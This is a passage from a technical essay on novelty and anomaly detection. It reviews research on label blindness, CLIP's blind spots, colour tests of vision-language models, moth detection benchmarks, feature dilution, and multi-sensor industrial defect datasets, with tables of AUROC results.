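where *I* is mutual information and *β* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises information about the image, and the second rewards information about the task. The features must also be sufficient, which means that they keep everything the image reveals about the task.

Under these conditions, *I*(*x*₂; *z*) = 0. Any information about colour would increase the penalty without increasing the reward, so the best features contain none. If the known and novel classes differ only in colour, a detector that uses these features can do no better than chance. Choosing different known classes does not help, because selecting images by colour gives no information about their shape. Yang and colleagues call this label blindness.

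The proof requires strictly independent parts and training that compresses the image as far as the task allows. Real data seldom meet the first condition exactly, but the researchers use a standard inequality to show that the minimum error is still high when the parts share little information. Real networks may not meet the second condition. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's classifier, 503 directions survived, which suggests that compression can be far from complete. The guarantee fails when a novel object also differs in *x*₁.

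The paper concludes that ignoring labels is unsafe, but training on labels is only sure to preserve the distinctions needed to predict them. If *y*₁ is the label "A or B", the same algebra removes colour from a classifier trained on labels, so it cannot detect species C.

A theorem by Federici and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, limits every form of pretraining. If one set of features keeps less information about the image than another, there is some label that only the fuller set can predict. Broader training can change which labels the network cannot predict, but some will remain as long as it compresses its images at all.

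Yang and colleagues used three image collections, which covered facial expressions, car models and dishes of food. They held out a random quarter of the classes in each collection and repeated this three times. Because the known and novel classes came from the same collection, their images looked much alike, and the same person's face could appear in both groups with different expressions.

| Detector | Training | Faces | Cars | Food |
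|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR with Mahalanobis distance | Altered copies | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Diffusion model | Filling in hidden parts of images | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, highest class probability | Captions | 0.587 | 0.765 | 0.805 |

The figures are AUROCs. The two methods without labels or captions performed close to chance, except for SimCLR on food. CLIPN, a version of CLIP made for novelty detection, beat the labelled classifier on cars and food but not on faces. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the captions. Many captions gave a car's make and model, whereas some pictures captioned "angry" showed no face, only something like an angry fist.

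CLIPN's success is therefore weaker evidence about new categories than it seems, because its pretraining captions probably named many of the "novel" cars. SimCLR and the diffusion model, which trained without labels, did poorly, but they learned only from small images of the known classes. The experiment therefore tests their training objectives, not the benefit of pretraining on a large, varied collection. SimCLR did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the classes look less alike.

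### Image pairs that CLIP encoded alike

In an earlier study, *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for gaps in CLIP, a network trained on a vast collection of images. They searched for pairs of images that CLIP encoded almost identically although they looked clearly different. They used DINOv2, a self-supervised network trained on images without text, as a reference. They kept a pair if the cosine similarity between the two images' feature vectors was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

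The MMVP test consists of 150 of these "CLIP-blind" pairs, with a simple question about each image, such as which way a dog is facing. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would earn 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V trailed people by more than 50 points.

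CLIP did relatively well on colour. Tong and colleagues sorted the failures into nine kinds and tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs of each. Larger models and more data helped with only two kinds, "color and appearance" and "state and condition". Six of the ten models matched 10 of the 15 colour pairs correctly, while none matched more than 4 of the 15 orientation pairs. Captions that mention colours often and directions rarely could explain this difference, though 15 pairs is a very small sample.

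The search could find only differences that DINOv2 encoded, so no pair would have revealed a property that both networks had lost. This is a serious limit on listing a model's blind spots by comparing it with another model.

It is also unclear how much information CLIP's encoder had lost. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) reports that generative models can extract more information from the same encoder than CLIP does by matching images to text. One of its tests suggests that LLaVA-1.5, which has a CLIP encoder, used the image too little when it wrote its answers. If so, part of the failure comes from the decision rule.

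Later models do much better. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives Qwen2.5-VL a score of 77.0% on MMVP, in a comparison of small models. If that figure counts single questions, guessing would score 50%, so it cannot be compared directly with the 2024 scores. On a newer collection of hard cases, *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, 82% and 84% in three broad groups of tasks, compared with 35%, 60% and 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 2024 results are therefore out of date as a description of vision-language models, though the newer models may still have many gaps.

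### Tests of colour itself

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 vision-language models on 11 kinds of colour task. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gaps below may have narrowed since.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Naming or spotting a colour | 82.9% | 92.0% |
| Finding an object of a given colour | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| Comparing colours | 71.3% | 79.8% |
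| Counting the colours in an image | 43.1% | 62.0% |
| Reading a figure hidden in coloured dots | 66.8% | 94.0% |

The models could represent colour, but did worst when they had to combine it with counting or perceiving a shape. Liang and colleagues turned the images grey and asked the same questions. Accuracy fell on most tasks, so the models had been using colour. On optical illusions and camouflaged animals, where colour misleads, most models improved.

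Another test recoloured images in nine ways and asked questions unrelated to colour. GPT-4o answered correctly for the original and every recoloured version of only 46.2% of the images, although asking it to reason step by step raised this to 69.9%. A novelty detector built on features this sensitive to irrelevant colours might flag a bleached larva of a known species as new.

Every ColorBench question about colour specifies which property the model should look at, but a novelty detector gets no such instruction. Even if a model can report that a larva is green when asked, a detector that uses the model's features may give green so little weight that it classifies the larva as familiar.

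### New moths in three regions

Open-Insect, which Chen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tests detection on real species. It covers moths from northeastern North America, western Europe and Central America, with three kinds of novel animal for each region:

- **Local moths** are species recorded in or just outside the region but missing from the training data. They stand in for undiscovered species.
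- **Non-local moths** come from Australia and stand in for invasive species.
- **Non-moths** are mostly other insects, with some arachnids.

Chen and colleagues compared 38 methods. The simplest, the highest class probability, remained among the best. The table gives its AUROC.

| Region | Known species | Local moths | Non-local moths | Non-moths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | 2,497 | 0.867 | 0.936 | 0.943 |
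| Western Europe | 2,603 | 0.860 | 0.932 | 0.945 |
| Central America | 636 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 |

Local moths were the hardest to detect because they are more closely related to the known species and tend to look more like them. In North America, a Mahalanobis distance matched the simple method on non-moths, at 0.944, but reached only 0.736 on local moths. Using the highest class score, which had worked best in Garrepalli's experiments, gave 0.738 on them. A method's rank on everyday photographs evidently predicts its rank on species poorly.

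Because the Central American collection is small, Chen and colleagues also tried starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. This improved one of their own methods from 0.878 to 0.92 on local moths. The improvement is good evidence for Dietterich's proposal, because ImageNet contains no moths, so the extra images showed neither the known species nor the novel ones.

Pretraining with BioCLIP, a foundation model trained on images of organisms and their names, helped more. With the same network design, it gave an AUROC of 0.902 for local moths, compared with 0.850 from ImageNet, even after the researchers removed the novel species that BioCLIP had already encountered. But accuracy on the known species also rose, from 83.6% to 91.1%. BioCLIP may therefore have supplied better versions of the features that the labels already required, and we cannot tell from this test whether the gain came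 from those or from features the labels leave out.

A builder can also train the network with auxiliary data, which are examples of things outside the known classes. For Central America, Chen and colleagues used 20 images each of 4,000 other moth species, and compared them with TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They trained the classifier to give the auxiliary images lower class scores overall.

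| Auxiliary data | Local moths | Non-local moths | Non-moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.939 |
| Other moths | 0.901 | 0.937 | 0.913 |

Auxiliary images of other moths helped detect new moths, while everyday photographs worked better for detecting non-moths. Choosing auxiliary data, like choosing features, therefore means guessing what will turn up. For a fixed number of images, including more species improved detection of local moths. But in the two regions with much more training data, the best method using auxiliary data beat the simple method on local moths by less than a point in North America and did slightly worse than it in Europe.

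The local moths are known to science, so the researchers also photographed 133 species on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, dozens of them probably undescribed. They set each threshold to allow at most 5% false alarms. Methods that had done well on the local moths of Central America also tended to catch more of the Barro Colorado species, so the benchmark is a reasonable guide to real discoveries. But its photographs are sharper than those from an automatic camera trap, so performance in the field could be worse.

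Open-Insect's main experiments mask the insect or its background, but do not isolate colour. On a subset of images, the simple method's AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.760 with the background masked and to 0.466 with the insect masked. The second mask left the moth's silhouette visible, so most of the evidence was probably in the colours and markings inside the outline. However, the classifier had never trained on masked moths, so it may have failed because the images were unfamiliar.

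Turning the test photographs grey would have the same weakness. A fair comparison would require training one classifier on colour photographs and another on grey copies of them, then comparing how many local moths each detects at the same false alarm rate.

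## The cost of keeping every feature

In a 2017 talk, Dietterich advised using all features to look for anomalies. But on an earlier slide, Dietterich inferred from the link between model complexity and error that "We must deliberately oversimplify our models!" when training data are scarce, and on a later slide warned that every component added to a model may introduce an error. These recommendations are compatible only if extra features are more useful to a novelty detector than to a classifier.

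The more features a builder keeps, the more of them are likely to separate the training examples by chance. Suppose a builder has five larvae of each of two species and measures a feature unrelated to species. When the ten values are sorted by size, the two species can fall in 252 equally likely orders, and in two of these all five larvae of one species come before all five of the other. So about one useless feature in 126 separates the training larvae perfectly. A builder who measures 1,000 independent useless features should expect about eight that do this, and a classifier that relies on them will do no better than chance on new larvae.

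A novelty detector needs data too, because the Mahalanobis distance requires estimating a variance for every feature and a covariance for every pair. That is 55 numbers for 10 features, 5,050 for 100 and 500,500 for 1,000. With 100 training photographs and 100 features, there is at least one direction in feature space in which the photographs do not vary, so the formula divides by zero. Treating the features as independent avoids this, but the detector then ignores how features vary together, such as leg length with body length.

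More training data would fix both problems. But extra features can also hurt a detector that has unlimited data.

### One odd feature among many

Suppose the builder knows exactly how the known larvae are distributed. Each larva has *d* independent features, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A new species differs by 4 standard deviations in a single feature.

One common novelty score is the sum of the squared deviations in every feature. In this example it equals the squared Mahalanobis distance and ranks larvae exactly as their probability density does. Another score uses only the largest deviation. The table gives each score's detection rate when the threshold allows 5% false alarms.

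| Number of features | Sum of squares | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 79% | 89% |
| 100 | 29% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 51% |

With 1,000 features, the sum of squares detects only twice as many of the new species as it would by rejecting larvae at random.

An ordinary feature adds 1 to the sum on average, but the amount varies widely, and this variation accumulates across features. Among known larvae, the sum over *d* features has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √(2*d*). The odd feature raises the average sum by 16. With 100 features, the standard deviation is about 14, so the increase is slightly more than one standard deviation. With 1,000 features, the standard deviation is about 45, so the increase is only about a third of one.

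An ordinary feature affects the largest deviation only if it happens to be the most extreme. Adding features makes it more likely that one of the ordinary ones will be, so the threshold has to rise, but it rises slowly, from 1.96 for one feature to 2.80 for 10, 3.47 for 100 and 4.05 for 1,000. Even with 1,000 features, a shift of 4 is close to the threshold. The odd feature itself crosses the threshold 70% of the time with 100 features and 48% with 1,000. The remaining detections in the table happen when unrelated features cross it by chance.

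The threshold for flagging an object must rise as features are added. In the tutorial slides *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) consider a rule that flags any object more than three standard deviations from the mean in any feature. They calculate that with one feature, the rule falsely flags 0.27% of ordinary objects. This rises to 2.7% with 10 features, 24% with 100 and 93% with 1,000.

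Suppose someone had followed Dietterich's advice about colour, added a single colour feature to BugID's 990-entry histogram, and scored the result with a sum of squares. If the entries had been independent, the system would have missed a new species 4 standard deviations away in colour about 90% of the time, and the builder might have concluded that colour was useless.

However, the largest deviation can be the worse score when the difference is spread over many features. Suppose the new species differs by 0.4 standard deviations in each of 100 features. The squares of the shifts still add up to 16, so the sum of squares does as well as before, but no single feature stands out. A compromise is to divide the features into ten groups of ten, add up the squares within each group, and raise an alarm if any group's total is too high.

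| Score, with 100 features | One feature shifted by 4 | All features shifted by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 29% | 29% |
| Ten groups of ten | 52% | 15% |
| Largest deviation | 72% | 11% |

Someone choosing among these scores is guessing whether the new class will differ a lot in one respect or a little in many.

### Is there no free lunch?

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, prove a general version of the first column of the dilution table. When the score is the probability density and the novel class is shifted in one direction, the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d* once the number of features, *d*, is large. With a hundred times as many features, the gap is a tenth as large. They conclude that no detector can succeed at everything, and that a builder has to supply some guidance about which features matter.

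The theorem supports less than that. Reiss and colleagues argue that a shift along one feature is equivalent to a shift along a mixture of them, because rotating the data turns one into the other, but this holds only for scores that depend just on distance from the centre, such as the sum of squares. The largest deviation is not such a score, and it loses power much more slowly as features are added. Even with a million independent features, it would detect about 12% of the species shifted by 4, slightly more than the sum of squares detects with 1,000. This advantage requires features that each measure one recognisable property, so that a new species is likely to be extreme in one of them, and a histogram of patches doesn't provide such features.

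Dilution also requires irrelevant features. If a new species differs by 1 standard deviation in every feature, the sum of squares detects 17% of it with one feature and more than 99% with 100. In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* (2012), Zimek and colleagues simulated an outlier 2 standard deviations from the mean in either all the features or only some of them. They conclude that additional features make an outlier easier to find if it deviates in all of them, and that irrelevant ones can hide it. In the abstract, they complain that people lump this problem together with several others as the "curse of dimensionality".

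One of those other problems is that distances become more alike as features are added, so an object's nearest and farthest neighbours end up almost equally far away. von Brünken and Zimek write that this effect is better explained by intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways the data vary, than by the number of columns. A thousand measurements that all vary with body size behave much like one measurement. BugID's 990 histogram entries were certainly not independent, so the dilution was probably less severe than the 90% above suggests.

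A detector could instead search for the particular combination of features in which an object looks odd. But 100 features have about 10³⁰ subsets, and if a program tries enough of them, every object will look odd in at least one. Zimek and colleagues recommend choosing a few candidate subsets before looking at the object. This keeps the statistics valid, but someone still has to decide which subsets to use.

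### Adding useless features to real data

Emmott, Das, Dietterich and two other Oregon State researchers tested dilution on real measurements in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015). Two years before Dietterich's slide, they warned of a "natural tendency to include any feature that could conceivably be informative". They expected irrelevant features to do more harm in anomaly detection than in classification, which has good methods for finding and removing them.

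They took 19 public datasets, on subjects from wine to particle physics, and divided each into normal and anomalous examples. They varied the difficulty, the number of anomalies and how tightly the anomalies clustered to produce 25,685 test sets, then ran eight algorithms on them. To make a useless feature, they picked a real one and gave each example a value drawn at random from that feature's column. The new feature had a realistic spread but carried no information about which examples were anomalous.

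They added useless features until the average distance between objects had grown by a factor of 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Distance grows with the square root of the number of features, so doubling the distance takes about four times as many features. For example, a dataset with 10 features receives 30 useless ones.

On 31% of the test sets without added features, no algorithm had an AUROC clearly better than a random ranking. At the highest level of added features, this share rose to 52%. The next table shows typical AUROCs for five of the algorithms, converted from the paper's averages, which are on a logarithmic scale.

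| Algorithm | No added features | Most added features |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Angle-based detection | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Isolation forest | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The kernel estimate and the Gaussian mixtures, which both model the density of the data, were among the best methods with the original features. When noise was present, they and the angle-based method lost the most, while the isolation forest lost about half as much. The isolation forest cuts the data along one feature at a time, so an extreme value in a single feature can isolate an object quickly. This probably protects the method in the same way that the largest deviation is protected. The result surprised Emmott and colleagues because the method's inventors had expected it to struggle when only a few of many features matter.

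These averages leave out the test sets on which every algorithm failed, which were more common at higher noise levels, so the table understates the damage. On the other hand, pure noise is worse than almost any feature a biologist would choose to measure. The choice of dataset and the choice of algorithm also influenced the results more than irrelevant features did. In a statistical model of the AUROCs, leaving out the dataset reduced the explained variation by 24 percentage points, compared with 5 for the algorithm and 2 for the level of irrelevant features.

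Rippel and colleagues got their best result on the factory photographs with all the directions, which is some evidence for keeping every feature. Dilution does occur, but a builder can't assume that a shorter list of features will do better.

### Hair colour that a detector missed

Reiss and colleagues first looked for dilution in the medical records of people with and without diabetes, a simpler case than networks trained on huge image collections, which produce features for many properties at once. They treated the healthy people as normal and added eight attributes one at a time, starting with the most relevant. Detection improved up to the fourth attribute and got worse with each one after that. Someone building a real detector would have no examples of the anomaly, so they could not rank the attributes this way or know to stop at four.

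They then tested image features on pictures of cars, posed faces and celebrities. In each test they chose one attribute, such as hair colour, and treated one of its values as normal and the rest as novel. They scored each image by its distance from its nearest neighbours among the training images. For comparison, they also trained a simple classifier on the same features with labelled examples of the anomalies, much as Garrepalli did with his oracle. These are the AUROCs for DINO, a network that learned from images without labels.

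| Novel attribute | Nearest neighbours | Trained on labelled anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Height from which the car is seen | 0.774 | 0.837 |
| Person's identity | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facial expression | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| Hair colour | 0.585 | 0.871 |
| Beard style | 0.606 | 0.942 |

A detector trained to find hair colour could do so, which shows that the network had kept that information. But the ordinary detector did little better than guessing, because faces also differ in hundreds of other ways. Keeping hair colour in the representation is therefore not enough, although, as with the oracle, part of the gap between the two detectors may come only from the first having labelled examples.

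In another experiment, Reiss and colleagues treated one value of an attribute as novel and all the others as known. They first trained the network further to name the known values of either that attribute or a different one. The table shows average AUROCs for the nearest-neighbour score.

| Images | Trained on the relevant attribute | No further training | Trained on a different attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
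| Cars | 0.833 | 0.762 | 0.643 |
| Posed faces | 0.902 | 0.833 | 0.760 |
| Celebrities | 0.619 | 0.542 | 0.572 |

The last column resembles BugID's situation, in which the labels depend on one property and the novelty lies in another. Training on the wrong attribute gave worse results than no further training for two of the three collections, but it left most of the information in place. With labelled anomalies, the AUROC for the height from which a car is seen fell from 0.886 to 0.787; for every other attribute it fell by less than 0.03 or did not fall at all. So further training on the wrong labels mostly made the evidence harder to detect with the nearest-neighbour score.

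Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, generalizes from these results that a successful detector must use the smallest set of attributes that includes the one in which the anomaly differs. In his example, someone adds birds with very long beaks to a collection of bird photographs that varies in species, pose and background. A detector that measured only beak length would find them easily, but nobody knew in advance that beaks would matter. A representation that covers every possible attribute makes the long beaks hard to detect among all the other variation.

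The principle is impossible to follow because the builder would have to know which attribute will be anomalous, so Hoshen recommends educated guesses. For security cameras, he and Reiss assumed that unusual events involve an unusual object type, speed or human pose, and built a detector from those three properties alone. Hoshen reports that it gave the best results on the three most popular datasets. This success is less impressive because those datasets had also informed the guesses.

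He admits that such guesses are hardest in scientific discovery, where the next anomaly may involve anything. They are easier with insects, because entomologists already know many of the ways species differ and know that the texture of the tray beneath a larva doesn't distinguish one species from another.

Hoshen's own account of progress also counts against a strict reading of the principle. The AUROC for detection on CIFAR-10 rose from about 0.65 to nearly 0.99 in five years, mainly because researchers adopted the broad features of large pretrained networks. A novel kind of object differs from the known ones in many of those features at once, so the irrelevant features do little to obscure the difference.

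### Why rare is not the same as new

One alternative to using features is to model the joint probability of all the pixels and reject improbable images. This discards no information, but Hoshen gives two reasons why it tends to fail. First, images have too many pixels for a model to learn their joint distribution accurately from a realistic number of examples. Second, an image can be rare for an irrelevant reason, such as a small change in the background. The logarithm of an image's density is a sum of contributions from its pixels, and in a photograph of a small larva most of those pixels show background.

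Rejecting low-density images can also fail when the model is perfect. If images consist of 1,000 independent pixels, each normally distributed around the same mid-grey with variance 1, the sum of squared deviations is between about 914 and 1,090 for 95% of them. A uniform mid-grey image has a sum of 0, and therefore a higher density than any of these. Any density threshold low enough to accept an ordinary image will also accept the uniform one, even though it looks nothing like an ordinary image. Smooth, simple images of a new kind can be accepted for the same reason.

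Rejecting densities that are too high as well as too low would catch the grey image, but it would still miss a novel image that is smoother than usual in one half and rougher in the other, if the two effects cancel.

Density also depends on the form in which the builder records the measurements. Suppose the known larvae have body widths spread evenly between 1 and 3 millimetres. One builder records the width, a second records its square, and a third records its natural logarithm. Each can calculate the other two numbers exactly, so they all have the same information.

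| Recorded measurement | Density at the narrowest | Density at the widest | Larvae rejected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.5 | 0.5 | None in particular |
| Square of width | 0.25 | 0.083 | The widest |
| Logarithm of width | 0.5 | 1.5 | The narrowest |

The second builder's detector ranks the widest larvae as the most anomalous, and the third builder's ranks them as the least. Both have the density right. Density is probability per unit of measurement, and stretching part of the scale spreads the same larvae over more units, so their density falls. Whether a larva has low density therefore depends on the representation, however well the model fits.

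Total variation distance sets the same ceiling on detection for all three builders, because the ceiling depends on which larvae a rule rejects and not on the scale used. The rule that a density model produces does change with the scale. A rule that rejects the narrowest 2.5% and the widest 2.5% will reject the same larvae on every scale, but it will never reject one for falling into an empty gap in the middle.

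Choosing features has an even larger effect than choosing a scale. Reiss and colleagues describe an explorer looking at stones in a mine, including the largest, the hardest and the softest. Which stone is the most anomalous depends on what the explorer decides to measure and how they weigh size against hardness. Emmott and colleagues similarly point out that without labels, software users can define the task only by choosing features. Using every feature is therefore also a way of defining the task, and a change of lamp will then count as a discovery unless the score allows for it.

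### Features and attackers

The calculations so far assume that nobody deliberately makes novel objects look ordinary. In computer security, attackers often do. Emmott and colleagues mention that attackers constantly change their methods and try to blend in with normal activity. Dropping features can help or hinder such attackers.

Extra features help an attacker evade a detector that sums squared deviations. With one feature, the attacker must stay within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean to avoid a 5% threshold. With 100 features, the threshold for the sum is about 124, so an attacker who can make 99 of them exactly average can push the last one 11 standard deviations out without setting off an alarm. A detector that uses only the largest deviation is much less vulnerable, because its limit is 3.47 standard deviations however ordinary the other features are.

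Many small changes can also add up. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of 10. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.1 can move the score by 10, a full standard deviation. If the score used only one feature, the same limit would allow a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

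An attacker may be able to change only a few features, but by as much as necessary. Feature selection then makes evasion easier, because an attacker facing a detector with three inputs has to imitate normal behaviour in only three respects. Selecting features based on known attacks is particularly risky, since it removes inputs that were irrelevant to past attacks but may reveal new ones. Whether more features are safer depends on whether the attacker is limited by how many features they can change or by how much they can change each one.

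Inputs that are only accidentally related to the class are a weakness under either limit. For example, a classifier that receives colour may learn the tint of the lamp used in a photography session. Anyone who can change the lamp can then change the classifier's answer without touching the insect. Leaving colour out of the classifier removes this weakness, and a novelty detector that still receives colour could flag the odd lighting.

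### One list for naming, another for rejecting

This suggests resolving the conflict in Dietterich's advice by giving the classifier a short list of selected features and a separate novelty detector a longer one. Dietterich's 2017 article already describes a system with a separate detector, which screens every input before it reaches the classifier. Both parts receive the same input in his diagram, but the design doesn't require that.

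With separate lists, the classifier stays as simple as before, so the objection that complex models need more data no longer applies to it. Colour can't cause it to misidentify a stonefly. The extra features can worsen results for known larvae only by causing false alarms, which the builder caps by setting the threshold using known larvae held back from training.

If the false alarm rate is held fixed, adding a feature makes a detector miss more novelties that differ in other features. Suppose a detector measures only shape. It detects 98% of a new species whose shape is 4 standard deviations from the average, but only 5% of one whose colour is equally unusual. If the detector also measures colour and uses the larger of the two deviations, it detects 96% of each. Losing two percentage points on the first species is well worth gaining 91 on the second. But with 1,000 added features, it would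 detect only about half of each species, so the benefit of adding colour does not justify adding every feature.

Separate lists also don't improve a weak detector. In Dietterich's experiment with printed letters, keeping missed novelties below 5% meant rejecting half of the known letters. If a sample contained 1,000 known and 100 novel objects, an expert would have to look through about 595 rejected objects to find 95 new ones.

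The training data only partly determine which differences the detector treats as nuisance variation. If the known larvae include both freshly moulted pale ones and older dark ones, the detector will learn to accept a wide range of shades. But if every photograph was taken under the same lamp, the detector can't learn from them to accept the variation another lamp would cause. Somebody who knows that lamps get replaced has to photograph known larvae under several lamps, or remove the lamp's effect from the colour feature before the detector uses it.

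## What a second sensor reveals about defects and species

The case for choosing inputs differently assumes that some novel classes differ from the known ones mainly in something the builders chose not to measure. Whether such classes occur in practice is an empirical question. One way to answer it is to measure the same objects with several sensors and check which novel objects stand out in only some of the measurements. Engineers have done this with manufactured parts, and biologists have done something similar with insects.

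In tests such as Rippel and colleagues', detectors for manufactured parts learn only from flawless examples, so every kind of defect is a new class. These tests provide little evidence about feature selection, but they can show which defects a system would miss without a particular sensor.

### Colour and shape

In *The MVTec 3D-AD Dataset for Unsupervised 3D Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2021), Bergmann, Jin and colleagues used a scanner that records the position and colour of points on an object's surface. Their 4,147 scans cover ten products: bagels, carrots, cookies, peaches, potatoes, foam, rope, tyres, dowels and cable glands (fittings that grip a cable where it enters a housing). The test items include 41 types of defect. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2022) sorts most of them into holes, contamination, cracks, cuts and combinations of these,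 but a few products have their own defects, such as a wrong colour.

Some of these defects are hard to find in a colour photograph. Horwitz and Hoshen (2022), in *Back to the Feature*, give the examples of a hole in a cookie, which looks like another chocolate chip, and a dent in a potato, which is hard to distinguish from shadow and texture. Both are obvious in the 3D data. Other defects are hard to find by shape. A light scrape on a cable gland is clear in colour but too shallow for the scanner to resolve, and discoloured foam has a normal shape.

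Horwitz and Hoshen compared three detectors. The first used colour features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the second used a hand-made shape descriptor (a histogram of how the surface bends around each point), and the third joined the two sets of features. Each detector scored an item by the distance from its most unusual patch to the nearest patch from a flawless training item. The table gives AUROCs for five of the products and the average for all ten.

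| Product | Colour | Shape | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potato | 0.593 | 0.895 | 0.929 |
| Cookie | 0.687 | 0.769 | 0.888 |
| Peach | 0.713 | 0.774 | 0.904 |
| Cable gland | 0.840 | 0.533 | 0.765 |
| Foam | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.664 |
| Average of ten | 0.785 | 0.753 | 0.873 |

The colour detector did little better than guessing on potatoes, and the shape detector did little better than guessing on cable glands. Neither sensor would have been enough for a factory that made both. (The paper also gives the combined average as 0.865, but the ten product scores average 0.873.)

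Adding shape to colour made the detector worse on cable glands and foam. Yet the combined features located the foam defects much better, scoring 0.884 out of 1 compared with 0.555 for colour alone. The features therefore contained the evidence, and the weak point was probably the rule that turned it into one score per item. If a single patch decides that score, one badly measured patch on a flawless piece of foam can cause a false alarm.

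Bergmann and colleagues had already found that an extra input could make detection worse. For three detectors that divide space into small cubes, adding colour lowered the AUROC from 0.538 to 0.517, from 0.572 to 0.538, and from 0.699 to 0.609. Three other detectors, which used depth images, improved with colour, but none reached 0.6.

A poor result from a new sensor can come from the features computed from its data. When Horwitz and Hoshen began their study, a detector that used only colour outperformed every published method designed for 3D data, which could have persuaded a builder that the 3D scanner was a waste of money. But with the same scoring rule, raw depth values gave an AUROC of 0.528 and the histogram of surface bends gave 0.753.

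How a scanner records shape also matters. *Real-IAD MVN* (2026) introduces a dataset with maps of which way the surface faces, taken from five viewpoints. It reports that these maps are far better for finding subtle shape defects than colour alone or colour combined with ordinary 3D points.

### Infrared and laser scans

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sensor Object Anomaly Detection*, added a sensor that can reveal defects below the surface. Their dataset, MulSen-AD, covers 15 products, including capsules, screws, zippers and solar panels, with 14 types of defect. They photographed each object in colour, scanned its shape with a laser, and heated it repeatedly while an infrared camera recorded its temperature. A part that has come loose inside a lamp absorbs heat differently, so it can appear in the infrared image even when the outside looks normal.

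People then marked each defect in the data from each sensor, but only where they could see it. They could see 43.7% of the defects in all three kinds of data. Another 9.4% were visible only in colour, 9.2% only in infrared and 4.3% only in the laser scan. At least 13.5% of the defects were therefore not visible in the colour photograph.

Li and colleagues trained a detector for each sensor and another that merged the three scores. These are the AUROCs.

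| Product | Colour | Infrared | Laser | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic cylinder | 0.871 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.993 |
| Solar panel | 0.826 | 0.941 | 0.400 | 0.949 |
| Cotton | 0.868 | 0.922 | 0.835 | 0.960 |
| Nut | 0.976 | 0.590 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| Screen | 0.759 | 0.991 | 0.756 | 0.938 |
| Flat pad | 0.710 | 0.950 | 0.830 | 0.863 |
| Average of 15 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.668 | 0.961 |

Using all three sensors gave the best average result. The combination beat the best single sensor on eight products, tied with it on three and did worse on four: the nut, the screen, the flat pad and the plastic cylinder.

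Adding a sensor can make detection worse. For the nut, colour alone reached 0.976, and adding only infrared lowered this to 0.769. Infrared was not much better than guessing on nuts, and because the training data contained only flawless items, the detector could not learn that infrared was a poor guide to nut defects. This is the same dilution problem, caused here by one uninformative sensor instead of many uninformative features.

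All three sensors together averaged 0.961, while using the same single sensor for every product gives at most 0.911. Picking the best single sensor for each product would have averaged slightly more, 0.965, but nobody can make that choice without seeing the scores or knowing which defects will turn up. On these data, the extra sensors mainly protected the builder from choosing the wrong one.

The results for individual products are imprecise because each product had only ten flawless test items. One flawless item with an unusually high score could lower a product's AUROC by as much as 0.1, which is more than the drops for the flat pad and the screen.

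The laser's low average is also partly due to the detector, because a different method scored 0.784 on the same scans. People could see more of the cotton defects in the laser scans than in the other images, yet the laser detector scored lowest of the three on cotton.

### Battery electrodes from a production line

Sui, Lichau and colleagues (2026), in *LIBAD*, collected real defects from factory lines that make electrodes for lithium-ion batteries, whereas Li and colleagues made theirs by hand and Bergmann and colleagues also fabricated theirs. These electrodes are long sheets coated on both sides. The researchers cut out 744 patches, 383 of which had defects of 11 types, such as scratches, pinholes and coating that had come away. They photographed both sides in greyscale and took X-ray images, which record density through the whole thickness.

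Some defects showed up in both the photograph and the X-ray, and others mainly in one or the other. Sui and colleagues warn that it is hard to say exactly which defects are visible in which images, because their appearance is complex and nobody fully understands how each should look.

The X-rays also led the researchers to relabel the whole collection. Experienced engineers had already labelled the patches, but the X-ray images showed irregular density under the surface that did not fit some of those labels. A missing sensor can therefore cause errors in the list of categories as well as in the detector.

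For detection, Sui and colleagues used X-ray images from a machine fast enough for a production line. The X-ray pixels are about 23 times as wide as the camera's, so the images show far less detail. The table gives the AUROC and the false alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the defects.

| Input and method | AUROC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, standard method | 0.842 | 67.6% |
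| X-ray, standard method | 0.712 | 89.9% |
| Both, standard method | 0.865 | 60.4% |
| Both, new method | 0.867 | 54.3% |

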